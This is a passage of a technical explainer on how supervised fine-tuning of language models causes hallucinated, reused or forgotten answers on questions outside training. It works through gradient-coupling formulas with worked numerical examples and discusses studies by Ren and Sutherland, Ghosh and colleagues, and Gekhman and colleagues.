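# How supervised fine-tuning on one question spreads fabricated answers to other questions

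## What one training step does to the answers to other questions

Supervised fine-tuning is the further training of a pretrained language model on example questions with fixed target answers. Developers routinely use it to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions or follows instructions. Training adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers from which it computes its output, until each target answer becomes likely when its question appears. The same weights produce the answers to every other question, so making one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others. Some of these changes are useful, because a model trained on a few thousand questions learns to answer other questions in the same form. Other changes replace right answers with wrong ones or make invented answers more likely.

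The effect is easiest to see in closed-book question answering, where the model answers from its weights alone. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), for example, use short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, such as "What is the capital of France?", in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. Chlon and Huang (2026) point out in *When Thoughts Become Memory* that fine-tuning a whole model adds no storage for new facts, because training changes the bits that already store the model.

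Most experiments on the subject share a design. The experimenter records the model's answers before fine-tuning, trains it on one set of questions, and tests it on questions held out of training. An unknown fact is a training fact that the model never answers correctly before fine-tuning, however the experimenter prompts it or samples from it. Kaplan and colleagues ask the model each question 20 times, with a different random choice of worked examples in the prompt each time, and treat a fact as known only if the model answers correctly every time.

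### Three effects that share the name "hallucination"

Researchers use "hallucination" for three effects of fine-tuning that need different evidence.

A reused answer is all or part of an answer that the model learned for one training question and then gives to a different question. Ren and Sutherland (2025) describe this reuse in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, where a model answers question A with phrases or facts from the response to question B.

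A default guess is the answer a model tends to give when it does not know. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a way training could produce one. The pretrained model has almost no useful information about some training questions. Fitting each of these answers separately is hard, but the model can still lower its training error by ignoring the question and giving the mix of answers that fits such questions best on average, which they call a "blind guess". With fixed target answers, the best mix gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar training questions. If 40 per cent of the unfamiliar towns in a training set are in Greece, the blind guess gives Greece a probability of 40 per cent for every unfamiliar town.

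A lost answer is a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues use the word "hallucination" only for this case and regard it as a form of forgetting.

A single wrong answer can count as both lost and reused, which is partly why people confuse the terms. Counting lost answers requires only the model's answers from before and after training, but the count doesn't show where the wrong answers came from. To show that an answer was reused, an experimenter has to trace it to a particular training question. Showing that it is a default guess requires changing the target answers of the unfamiliar training questions and checking that the guesses on new unfamiliar questions change with them. A model can also pick up many reused answers and default guesses without losing any facts, if it had no right answers to those questions before training.

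### Logits, softmax and log-probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

π_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V)]

Here z_i is the logit of token i, π_i is its probability and V is the vocabulary size. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

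The log-probability of an answer is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0 for a certain answer, about −0.7 for a probability of one half, and about −2.3 for one in ten. Adding a fixed amount to the log-probability multiplies the probability by a fixed factor, so a gain of 0.7 roughly doubles an answer's probability whether it started at one in a thousand or one in ten. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reduce the loss, which is minus the log-probability of the target answer. The loss is close to zero when the model gives the target nearly all the probability, and large when it gives the target almost none.

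Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A training step subtracts from each weight its entry in the gradient multiplied by a small number, the learning rate η.

### The one-step formula

Let u be the question in the training step and o any other question whose answers someone wants to watch. For an answer one token long, Ren and Sutherland derive

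change in log π(o) = −η · A(o) · K(o,u) · G(u) + terms of order η²

The left side is a column of V numbers, each the change in log-probability of one possible answer to question o. The product on the right is easiest to read from right to left, the order in which the step takes effect.

G(u) is the residual π(u) − y(u), where π(u) is the model's predicted probabilities for question u, and y(u) is 1 for the target answer and 0 for every other answer. It is the slope of the loss with respect to the logits, because the loss equals −z_target plus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, and the slope of that logarithm in z_i is π_i. The residual is negative on the target and positive or zero on every other answer, and its entries add up to zero. Because the formula has a minus sign, the step pushes the target up and every other answer down in proportion to its probability before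 the step.

K(o,u) describes how a training step on question u affects question o. Let J(u) be the table of gradients of each logit for question u with respect to each weight. The step changes the weights by −η · J(u)ᵀ · G(u), where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. To a first approximation, this shifts the logits for question o by J(o) times the weight change, which is −η · J(o) · J(u)ᵀ · G(u). K(o,u) is the product J(o) · J(u)ᵀ. This product is the coupling between the two questions, known in the literature as the empirical neural tangent kernel. If the questions rely on different weights, or on the same weights in unrelated ways, the coupling is near zero and the step barely changes the logits for o. If the coupling is strong, the logits for o move much as those for u do. Because K is a V-by-V table rather than a single number, a push on one answer to u, such as Greece, can also move a related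 answer to o, such as Cyprus.

Ren and Sutherland note that computing K directly for a language model takes a huge amount of computation. Each J has one column for every weight in the model, and the multiplication must be repeated for each token of each example. Many experimenters therefore use overlap instead, which is the similarity between the internal representations of two questions or subjects, usually measured as a cosine. Overlap takes much less computation, but how well it stands in for coupling has to be tested experimentally.

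A(o) turns changes in logits into changes in log-probability. It equals I − 1πᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones and π holds the current probabilities for question o. Multiplying by it subtracts the probability-weighted average logit change from each logit change. Ren calls it a centering operator in his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025). The probability-weighted average of the resulting log-probability changes is exactly zero, so the probabilities still sum to one to first order in η. The subtraction also shrinks the effect of raising the logit of an answer that is already likely. If question o already gives Greece nearly all its probability, the weighted average nearly equals the increase in Greece's logit, so Greece's log-probability barely changes.

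The terms of order η² contain everything a linear approximation misses, such as the curvature of the softmax and of the network. They shrink quickly as the step gets smaller.

Real fine-tuning differs from the formula in a few ways that don't change its structure. A step usually averages the contributions of a batch of questions. Developers mostly use Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient separately for each weight. This inserts a rescaling matrix between J(o) and J(u)ᵀ, so the effective coupling depends on the optimiser as well as the model. Most answers also have several tokens, each of which depends on those before it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, simplifies by applying the formula only to the first token of the answer. Ren and Sutherland instead sum the product over all the tokens of the training answer.

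They first test the formula on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One training step on an image of a 4, with a learning rate large enough to make the changes visible, raises the probability of the label "4" for other images of a 4. It also raises that probability for images of a 9, which look rather like a 4, but barely changes the predictions for an image of a 0. Ren remarks that the network's coupling matches what people would see as similar, which the formula does not guarantee.

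### An illustration: Bergadena and Milan

Kaplan and colleagues made up a town, Bergadena, from parts of the names Bergamo and Pasadena. They found that models trained to place such invented towns in real countries began to misplace real cities. In their opening figure, a model trained to place Bergadena in Greece then misplaces Milan. The names below are theirs, but the numbers are invented for illustration.

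Suppose there are only three possible answers, Greece, Italy and Spain, always listed in that order. The model represents each place as a direction of length one in its internal space, and each answer's logit is a weighted sum of that direction's entries. Training changes only the weights, with a learning rate of 1. K is then the overlap (dot product) of the two places' directions times the identity matrix, so a push on the Greece logit for one place moves only the Greece logit for the other, in proportion to the overlap. The model that Kaplan and colleagues use to explain their results has the same form, except that the answers also have directions, which may partly align. This example is the special case where the answer directions are perpendicular and of length one.

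At the start, the model gives "Where is Bergadena?" the probabilities (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) for Greece, Italy and Spain. The target is Greece, or (1, 0, 0), so the residual is (−0.9, 0.6, 0.3). "Where is Milan?" starts with logits (0, 2, 0), which the softmax turns into 0.79 for Italy and 0.11 each for Greece and Spain.

With an overlap of 0.7, one step on Bergadena adds −0.7 times the residual, or (0.63, −0.42, −0.21), to Milan's logits, which become (0.63, 1.58, −0.21). For Milan, the probability of Greece is now 0.25 and the probability of Italy is 0.64, although the training step did not include Milan.

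The formula gives nearly the same result. The average logit change, weighted by Milan's starting probabilities, is −0.29. Subtracting it, as A does, gives changes in log-probability of +0.92 for Greece, −0.13 for Italy and +0.08 for Spain. The new probabilities are then about 0.27, 0.69 and 0.11. They add up to 1.07 because the formula omits terms of order η², which are not small at a learning rate of 1. The other figures here avoid this error because they are calculated by adding the change to the logits and applying the softmax again.

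Each further step starts from a smaller residual, because the model has by then partly learned the answer for Bergadena.

| Steps on Bergadena → Greece | Bergadena: Greece | Milan, overlap 0.7: Greece | Milan, overlap 0.7: Italy | Milan, overlap 0.1: Greece | Milan, overlap 0.1: Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
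| 3 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.75 |

After three steps at an overlap of 0.7, the model gives Greece a probability of 0.53 for Milan and Italy 0.39. This is a lost answer, because the model had Milan right before training, and also a reused answer, because Greece is the answer it was trained to give for Bergadena. At an overlap of 0.1, Italy still has a probability of 0.75, so an accuracy test would show no error. But the model is slightly less confident in Italy than before, and that loss would matter if training on hundreds of other new towns had the same effect.

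Whether an answer flips also depends on how large its original lead was. Three training steps on the Bergadena question raise Greece relative to Italy by 3.29 logits for Bergadena, and by 3.29 times the overlap for Milan. Italy originally led by 2 logits for Milan, so that answer flips after three steps if the overlap is above about 0.61. If the lead had been 4, Italy would have stayed ahead even with an overlap of 0.7. Forecasting which answers will be lost therefore requires both the overlap and the original lead.

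The two overlaps in the illustration exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Kaplan and colleagues compared representations in a model's last layer before any fine-tuning. The average cosine with real cities was 0.71 for invented names like Bergadena and 0.45 for random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", well above the illustration's 0.1. With an overlap of 0.45, the correct answer, Italy, still leads after three steps, 0.57 to 0.34, but by a much smaller margin.

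The same coupling helps when the answers agree. If the target for Bergadena had been Italy, one step at an overlap of 0.7 would have raised the probability of Italy for Milan from 0.79 to 0.85. More generally, Ren and Sutherland argue that a model generalises well to the extent that learning from training questions keeps reducing its error on test questions, and this effect depends on K.

### Why unknown facts push harder

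Training has a much smaller effect on Milan if Bergadena is replaced with a town that the model already knows is in Greece, such as Volos, with the same overlap of 0.7 with Milan. Before the step, the model's probabilities for Volos are (0.95, 0.03, 0.02), so the residual is (−0.05, 0.03, 0.02). One training step raises the probability of Greece for Milan only from 0.107 to 0.112, and three steps raise it to 0.12. The coupling, target answer and learning rate are the same as before. Only the residual has changed, which reduces the push on Greece from 0.9 to 0.05, a factor of 18.

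In general, if the model gives the target answer probability p, the residual is −(1 − p) on the target and positive on the other answers, where the entries add up to 1 − p. The total size of the residual, ignoring signs, is therefore 2(1 − p), which depends only on p. For an unknown fact, p is close to zero almost by definition, because a model that gave the answer an appreciable probability would sometimes produce it when sampled repeatedly. The total size therefore starts near its maximum of 2 for unknown facts and near zero for well-known ones.

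Unknown facts also push for longer. In the illustration, after three steps the model still gives Greece a probability of only 0.71 for Bergadena. The remaining residual of 0.29 is almost six times the residual for Volos before its first step. Each fact's push fades as the model learns it, but a long list of unknown facts supplies new residuals throughout training. Looking at a single step can't show how these add up over thousands of invented names, because that depends on the whole training set.

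Known facts can also produce large residuals early in training, because the residual depends on the probability of the exact target text. If the model would have answered "Milan is in Italy", the bare target "Italy" starts out unlikely even though the model knows the fact. This lasts until the model has learned the expected form of answer. The early updates mostly teach that form, which every question in the set shares, and do not favour one country over another.

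Second, the argument compares G for known and unknown facts while holding K constant, but the coupling between an unknown town and Milan may not equal the coupling between a familiar town and Milan. An unfamiliar name may sit far from every real place in the model's internal space, in which case its large residual has little effect on answers about those places. Large damage requires both a large residual and a strong coupling. In the illustration, one step on Bergadena at an overlap of 0.1 raises the probability of "Greece" for Milan from 0.107 to 0.121, not much more than one step on Volos does at an overlap of 0.7.

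The formula also doesn't determine which of the three effects a given push will produce. Strong coupling between one training question and one held-out question can make the model reuse the training answer on the held-out question. It can also make the model lose a correct answer there if that answer had only a thin margin. A default guess would need moderate coupling among unfamiliar questions in general, so that the residuals of all of them add up on every unfamiliar question. This last explanation is a conjecture about how the two accounts fit together, since Kang and colleagues reason from the loss and don't use K.

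### Does the coupling at the start still hold at the end?

K stayed constant in the illustration because training changed only the readout, not the directions for Bergadena and Milan. Fine-tuning an actual language model usually also changes the layers that produce those directions, which changes K. Ren and Sutherland think a constant K may be too strong an assumption for fine-tuning language models, so they assume only that the relative influence of one training question on other questions stays fairly stable. For example, if a step on Bergadena affects Milan more than Madrid at the beginning, it should still do so later, even if both effects have grown or shrunk.

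*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) makes a similar claim, which it uses to choose training data. Its experiments found that K changed in size during fine-tuning but its direction stayed remarkably stable. The paper also proves that if the direction is stable, training follows the same path as it would with the initial K, but at a different speed. One could then compute K once, at the starting weights, and use it throughout. However, the theorem assumes this stability, so whether it holds for a particular model, data set and length of training has to be measured.

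Kaplan and colleagues train on 16,000 questions in batches of 16, or 1,000 steps per pass through the data, and the model starts to forget known facts only after the first pass or two. Predicting this forgetting from a quantity computed before training therefore means accounting for the effects of at least a thousand steps.

The experiments test whether K at the starting weights, or the overlap, which takes less compute, still predicts on which held-out questions the answers will shift. Either could do this without predicting the size of each shift. Someone who wants to know which of a model's correct answers are at risk needs only their order, with Milan ahead of Madrid and both ahead of subjects unrelated to towns. Predicting an exact value, such as 0.53 for Greece on the Milan question, is much harder because it requires the size of K and the residuals at every step.

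## Answers to one question that become likelier for another

The Bergadena example used answers one word long, so one set of probabilities described each question. Most fine-tuning data contains longer answers, and a model can reuse part of one without reusing the rest. Ren and Sutherland extend the one-step formula to answers of any length. They also fine-tune several models and measure how the probabilities of many answers to the same question change during fine-tuning. They find that an answer the model learns for one training question also becomes steadily more likely as an answer to other training questions.

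### The formula for whole answers

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the earlier tokens, so its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

During supervised fine-tuning, the training program gives the model the question and the opening tokens of the target answer, instead of having it write its own answer. The program then compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually comes next. Practitioners call this teacher forcing. Each comparison produces one residual, so a 20-token answer produces 20 residuals, each from an input one token longer than the last.

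Ren and Sutherland treat each of these inputs much like a question of its own. Let u now stand for a training question together with its target answer, which is L tokens long, and let o stand for any question together with any answer to it. The change for token m of the answer in o is then

change in log π_m(o) = −η · A_m(o) · [K_m1(o,u) · G_1(u) + … + K_mL(o,u) · G_L(u)] + terms of order η²

G_1(u) is the residual at the first token of the training answer, G_2(u) is the residual at the second, and so on. K_m1(o,u) is the coupling between the input from which the model predicts token m of o and the input from which it predicts the first token of u. Every token of the training answer therefore affects the model's prediction of every token of the other answer. The change in the other answer's log-probability is the sum of the changes in log-probability of the tokens it contains.

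Because each input includes the earlier tokens of the answer, the coupling depends on the answers as well as the questions. Two inputs with different questions but the same partial answer share more text as the answer gets longer, so one would expect the coupling between them to grow with each token. Ren and Sutherland report results only for whole answers and do not check this.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect this growth would have. Suppose the model is trained to answer "Who created Sesame Street?" with "Jim Henson". The held-out question is "Who created Superman?", and its right answer starts with "Jerry", for Jerry Siegel. The model can start its answer with Jerry, Jim or Bob, and after "Jim" it can continue with Henson, Lee or Carrey.

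For Sesame Street, the model starts with probabilities of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) for the opening word and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for the word after "Jim". The residuals are (0.2, −0.8, 0.6) and (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Suppose the coupling between the two questions is 0.3 for the opening word and 0.9 for the word after "Jim", and ignore coupling between different positions. As in the Bergadena example, the learning rate is 1 and a push on one word moves only the same word's logit.

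| Superman question | Before | After one step on Sesame Street |
|---|---|---|
| "Jerry" as the opening word | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| "Jim" as the opening word | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| "Henson" after "Jim" | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| "Jim Henson" as the whole answer | 0.030 | 0.062 |

The wrong answer is now twice as probable, and about 60 per cent of the gain in its log-probability comes from the second word. The model still opens with "Jerry" most of the time, so a test that checks only its most likely answer would miss the change. But if it opens with "Jim", its most likely next word is now "Henson", whereas before the step it was "Lee".

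### Fourteen kinds of answer to one question

Ren and Sutherland randomly sampled 5,000 training examples from each of two public datasets. Anthropic-HH contains conversations between people and an AI assistant, and UltraFeedback contains instructions with responses of varying quality. Each example has a prompt, a preferred response and a less preferred one, but supervised fine-tuning uses only the prompt and the preferred response. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 500 million and 1.8 billion. The Pythia models share the same pretraining data and procedure.

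They picked 500 of the 5,000 training prompts as probes and paired each with 14 kinds of response. After every 25 updates, or 100 training examples, they computed the log-probability of each response given its prompt and averaged it over the 500 prompts for each kind, which gives 50 readings per kind for each pass through the data.

One of the prompts is a conversation that starts with someone asking how to get the smell of cigarettes out of a room. The preferred response asks the user what happened. The kinds of response that matter most here are these:

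| Response to the cigarette prompt | Example | Log-probability during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The trained response | Asks what happened with the smell | Rises throughout |
| The less preferred response | Offers more help if the user describes the situation | Rises slightly, then falls |
| ChatGPT rephrasings of the trained response | Asks for details about the odour | Rises slightly, then falls |
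| Preferred response to a test-set prompt | Remarks on an unsuccessful search for a recipe | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Unrelated English sentence | A purple cat dances under the stars | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The trained response with its words shuffled | The same words in random order | Falls throughout |
| Trained response to a different training prompt | Asks about next month's game releases | Keeps rising, more slowly than the trained response |

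The curves had similar shapes on both datasets and in all five models that Ren and Sutherland compare side by side (four Pythia models and the smaller Qwen).

The unrelated sentences start becoming less likely earlier than the test-set responses do, which supports the idea that a response gains more when it resembles the trained one. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to style, since the test-set responses read like answers to a question, as the trained responses do, while most of the unrelated sentences are descriptions.

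They also changed the training target. When they fine-tuned on the preferred response, its rephrasings lost probability more slowly than the answer the model had given before fine-tuning. Rephrasings of the less preferred response lost probability about as fast as that answer. When they fine-tuned on the less preferred response, the pattern reversed. This is stronger evidence than the shape of any one curve, because the prompts and candidate responses stayed the same and only the target changed.

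In the third comparison, they fine-tuned on several kinds of response in turn and measured the effect on the others. Responses written by ChatGPT raised each other's probability regardless of what they meant. Similarly, rephrasings that kept a response's format but changed its meaning were usually more likely than those that kept the meaning but changed the format. So coupling can be strong between responses that share only a style, which suggests how an answer could spread to an unrelated question.

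### Two upward pulls and one downward push

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so when the trained response becomes more likely, the others must become less likely in total. A rephrasing loses probability at the first word where it differs from the trained response. Suppose the two share their first three words. The model has the same input when it predicts the fourth word of either, so the training step directly lowers the probability of the rephrasing's fourth word. From the fifth word on, the inputs differ, and the rephrasing can gain probability from the vocabulary and style it shares with the trained response.

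Whether a response's probability rises or falls depends on which effect is larger. Shuffled words have little in common with natural text, so they get almost no upward pull and their probability falls from the start. Rephrasings and test-set responses get enough upward pull to become likelier at first. Ren and Sutherland attribute their later fall to the shrinking residual, which weakens the upward pull as the model learns the trained responses, until the downward push is larger.

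This explanation is incomplete, because the downward push comes from the same residuals and should weaken along with them. The balance between the upward and downward pushes must also change. Perhaps the model learns mostly the dataset's general style from the early residuals, which helps many responses, and learns the exact wording of particular responses from the later ones, which makes every other wording less likely. Ren and Sutherland do not test this.

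Two effects make the response to a different training prompt more likely as an answer to the cigarette prompt. Training on the cigarette prompt teaches the model to answer it in the style of the dataset, and the question about game releases is written in that style too. Training on the game prompt directly raises the probability of every token in the game response, and some of that increase carries over to the cigarette prompt through the coupling between the two inputs. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the second effect may be stronger, since its gradient comes from the response itself. Together, the two effects always outweigh the downward push.

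The test-set response serves as a control because it is also a preferred response from the same dataset and has just as little to do with cigarettes. The main difference is that the model never trained on it, and its curve turns down. Style alone therefore can't explain why the game response's curve keeps rising. It rises because the model learned that response for its own prompt.

Oddly, late in fine-tuning, a slightly reworded version of a good answer to the cigarette prompt becomes less likely, while an irrelevant answer to the same prompt becomes more likely. The irrelevant answer can gain probability for a long time and still be much less likely than the good one.

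### How far the curves support a claim about hallucination

Ren and Sutherland infer from the last of these curves that a fine-tuned model may reuse answers. They rightly call this a "hypothetical explanation" of why fine-tuning strengthens some hallucinations.

These results show the probability of texts supplied to the model, not what the model writes on its own. In the supervised runs, the average log-probability of the trained response rose from about −130 to about −90. A log-probability of −90 is a probability of roughly one in 10^39, so the model would hardly ever reproduce the response word for word, as is normal for long texts. If a response had 60 tokens, the typical token's probability would rise from 0.11 to 0.22. The response to a different prompt gains less than this, so the model's most likely answer to that prompt may not change. Most of the gain may also come from late tokens,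 as in the Superman example, where the model is given an opening that it would rarely write itself.

A second difficulty is that the probe prompts are training prompts, whereas a developer mostly cares about questions the model never trained on. To isolate the effect of training, Ren and Sutherland built another probe set whose prompts and responses all come from the test set. Comparing the curves by eye, they found that the two sets differed most for the preferred response, which the model had trained on in one set and never seen in the other. The difference was smaller for the response to a different prompt, smaller still for rephrasings that kept the meaning, and smallest for rephrasings that kept the format. This order fits their account, since the sets differed most for responses that training directly made more likely and least for those it could affect only through similarity.

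But a reused answer on a held-out question needs a different combination, a response from training paired with a prompt that is not:

| | Response trained for another prompt | Response never trained |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in the training set | Keeps rising | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Prompt not in the training set | Not measured | Measured with the second probe set |

The result that would fill the empty cell is hard to guess. Training on a prompt pulls the model's answers to it toward the dataset's style, and a held-out prompt doesn't get that direct pull. But a held-out prompt also has no trained response of its own, which on a training prompt rises in probability fastest and competes with the irrelevant response. The irrelevant response could therefore gain probability more slowly on a held-out prompt and still beat the other responses more often.

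The experiments also don't separate facts that the model knew before fine-tuning from those it did not. Ren and Sutherland say that their finding fits earlier reports that models hallucinate more after learning new facts. By the argument about residuals, an unknown fact should affect the answers to other prompts more than a familiar one. But many training responses contain no facts. The response to the cigarette prompt, for example, only asks what happened. The curves average over everything in the two datasets, so they can't show whether unknown facts contribute more than their share.

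The formula also suggests that training on one question should raise the probability of its answer more for similar questions than for unrelated ones. Ren and Sutherland chose the other training prompt at random, so their curve does not show this either. The learning curves in Ren's thesis again compare the trained response, a test-set response and the response to a different training prompt. Measuring the effect of similarity would require grouping the different prompts by how close they are to the probe and plotting a curve for each group.

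### Tracing wrong phrases back to the training set

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) studied what models write after instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, they looked for mistakes in the models' answers and then searched the training data for the source of those mistakes.

In the tracing study, Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, on either LIMA or Dolly. LIMA has 1,000 long responses, many of them from question-and-answer sites, and Dolly has about 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks. They trained for three passes over the data and tested on 800 instructions from a separate collection. The model always chose its most likely next token, so mistakes could not come from random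 sampling.

They also compared full fine-tuning, which can change all the model's weights, with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. This limits how much LoRA can change the model.

Four annotators, each with a doctorate in science or engineering, checked the responses against several outside sources and marked every phrase that was false or unhelpful for the instruction. A text search found about 72 per cent of the marked phrases in the training data. Ghosh and colleagues then gave the pretrained model the same text up to each token and checked how it ranked the next one. About 89 per cent of the tokens in these phrases were not ranked first, so fine-tuning probably introduced most of them.

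A text match alone is weak evidence, since a short phrase can turn up by chance among 15,000 responses. The annotators therefore read the training examples that contained each phrase and judged whether one of them was its source. They repeatedly found that the source dealt with a concept similar to the one in the test instruction. They traced 87 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen wrong phrases to the training data with full fine-tuning, compared with 13.9 per cent of 500 with LoRA.

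Some of the published cases, all from a model fine-tuned on Dolly, show what the annotators counted:

| Test question | Answer after full fine-tuning | Training example it was traced to | Answer after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest dog breed? | The Cheshire Cat | A list of famous cartoon cats | The Chihuahua |
| Who created Superman? | Jim Henson | The creators of Sesame Street | Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster |
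| When did Suetonius write *The Twelve Caesars*? | Around 100 B.C. | Julius Caesar's date of birth | The 2nd century AD |
| How did people get rid of pests before insecticides? | With a mosquito zapper | Advice on mosquitoes in the house | With smoke |

The links vary in strength. One of the most convincing involves a request for a LinkedIn profile template. The model responded with the career of a particular game designer, rewritten in the first person and including the name of his studio, and the training data contained his biography. Such a detailed answer is unlikely to have come from anywhere else. In another case, the annotators traced an answer about the longest and shortest English words partly to a training example about the longest basketball tournament and partly to one about the smallest atom. This resemblance is loose, and a different reader might have rejected the link.

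### What the counts can bear

Ghosh and colleagues describe the links as causal, but the counts rest on human judgements of resemblance. Among 15,000 training examples, someone who looks hard enough could find one on a related concept for many test questions. The LoRA result is a partial check on this. If the annotators had accepted every loose resemblance, they would have traced far more than 13.9 per cent of the LoRA model's wrong phrases to training examples. The check would be stronger if the annotators didn't know which model had written each answer, but Ghosh and colleagues don't say whether they knew.

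The gap between 87 and 13.9 per cent also doesn't show that LoRA prevents reuse in general. Both methods used the same learning rate and number of passes, so the LoRA model may have learned its training responses less thoroughly and had less to reuse. Both percentages are shares of each model's wrong phrases, so they don't measure how many mistakes it made. The evidence on that comes from separate quality ratings, in which GPT-4 scored the LoRA models higher on factual accuracy than the fully fine-tuned ones.

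Automatic measures found the sources less reliably than the annotators did. The average cosine similarity between the sentence vectors of a test example and the training example that annotators identified as its source was 0.418. A keyword from the wrong response appeared in its supposed source 61.6 per cent of the time. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that similarity of wording or meaning is often not enough to identify the exact example responsible. It's hard to tell how far above chance these figures are without the same measurements for randomly paired examples.

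The study's annotators also marked true statements that did not answer the question. For example, when asked for music to help someone fall asleep, the model gave sound advice about bedtimes and alcohol, which it had copied from a training response on sleeping better. Ghosh and colleagues saw the same copying in accurate responses, particularly to open-ended instructions. We would expect this if coupling causes the copying, because making the same words likelier for another question helps when those words happen to fit.

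In several of these mistakes, the model may have lost a correct answer as well as reused a wrong one. Ghosh and colleagues hold that the pretrained model already had the right knowledge in some cases, and the LoRA model's correct answers about dogs and Superman make that plausible. But the 87 per cent includes every wrong phrase, whether or not the pretrained model would have answered correctly, so it measures reuse rather than how many answers the model lost.

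Longer training responses seem to make reuse more common. LIMA's responses average about 2,500 tokens, and the model fine-tuned on them wrote responses averaging about 1,160. It often began correctly and then went on past what it knew, and Ghosh and colleagues found that some of the added material came from the training data. When they fine-tuned a model on LIMA responses that GPT-4 had shortened to about 520 tokens, it wrote about 540 tokens on average and, in a comparison by four human evaluators, invented much less. A model trained to give long answers has to keep choosing tokens after its reliable knowledge runs out, so there are more points at which it may choose a recently trained phrase.

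### Rewording the question

To test whether a shared concept triggers the reuse, the annotators rewrote some test questions to remove the concept that linked each question to its supposed source, then put them to the fine-tuned model again. If that concept caused the reuse, the borrowed phrase should disappear.

Ghosh and colleagues print six such cases about factual or practical questions, each with two rewordings. The original borrowed phrase came back in three of the twelve printed answers. Both rewordings of the dog question still produced the Cheshire Cat, and one version of the pest question again produced the mosquito zapper. In the other nine the answer changed, but seldom to a correct one. A question about who was "credited with" Superman's inception produced the name Chester Gould. They mark this as a success in their table, although Siegel and Shuster created the character. Another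 version produced Siegel and Bill Finger, which is half right. Rewording the question about Suetonius changed the date given for his book to August 1800.

One rewording of the sleep question stopped the model from repeating the advice about bedtimes and alcohol. The model instead gave, almost word for word, a different training response about sleep, which recommends dimming the lights. This is what one would expect if the wording determines which training example has the strongest influence.

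The other cases are harder to interpret. Some rewordings keep the concept they were supposed to remove, since a question about the smallest breed "in the canine world" is still about small dogs. Ghosh and colleagues chose the cases to include both successes and failures, so three in twelve is not an estimate of how often reuse persists. A model that is unsure of an answer may also change it when the wording changes, even if no particular training example caused the change.

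A more direct test would keep the question the same, remove the list of cartoon cats from Dolly, fine-tune again from the same starting weights, and check whether the model still names the Cheshire Cat as the smallest dog. Ghosh and colleagues did not run this experiment, and they did not compute the coupling between any test question and the example they blamed for the mistake. They report that their broader findings hold for other models of the period, including Mistral 7B, but the counts of traced phrases come from LLaMA-2 7B.

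## Unknown training facts and the loss of known ones

Ghosh and colleagues measured reuse, not how many answers a model lost. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured that loss in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sorted more than 90,000 questions by how well the pretrained model could already answer them. They then fine-tuned copies of one model on training sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and measured how much each copy could still recall.

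The model was the base version of PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google language model. A base version only continues text. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a collection of short questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", made from entries in the Wikidata database. Each question belongs to a relation, the kind of fact it asks for, such as a birthplace, a capital or a spouse.

### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

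Gekhman and colleagues call their sorting method SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). For each question, they build ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples of the same relation. For each prompt, they record the model's greedy answer, which always takes the most likely token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. That gives 170 answers per question, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference text exactly.

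| Category | Rule | Share of questions | Example and reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are correct | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but a sampled one is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist |
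| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County |

The wrong answers are often plausible. For the capital of Toledo District, some prompts produced Belmopan, the capital of Belize. For Benedict, the model gave Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas.

The Unknown category can include facts whose correct answers the model gives some probability. Gekhman and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.5, which squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 10 per cent and a single wrong rival has 90 per cent. After rescaling, the right answer appears in only 1.2 per cent of samples, so about one time in seven all 160 samples miss it and the fact is classed as Unknown. Such a fact still produces a large residual in training, with a total size of 1.8 out of a possible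 2.

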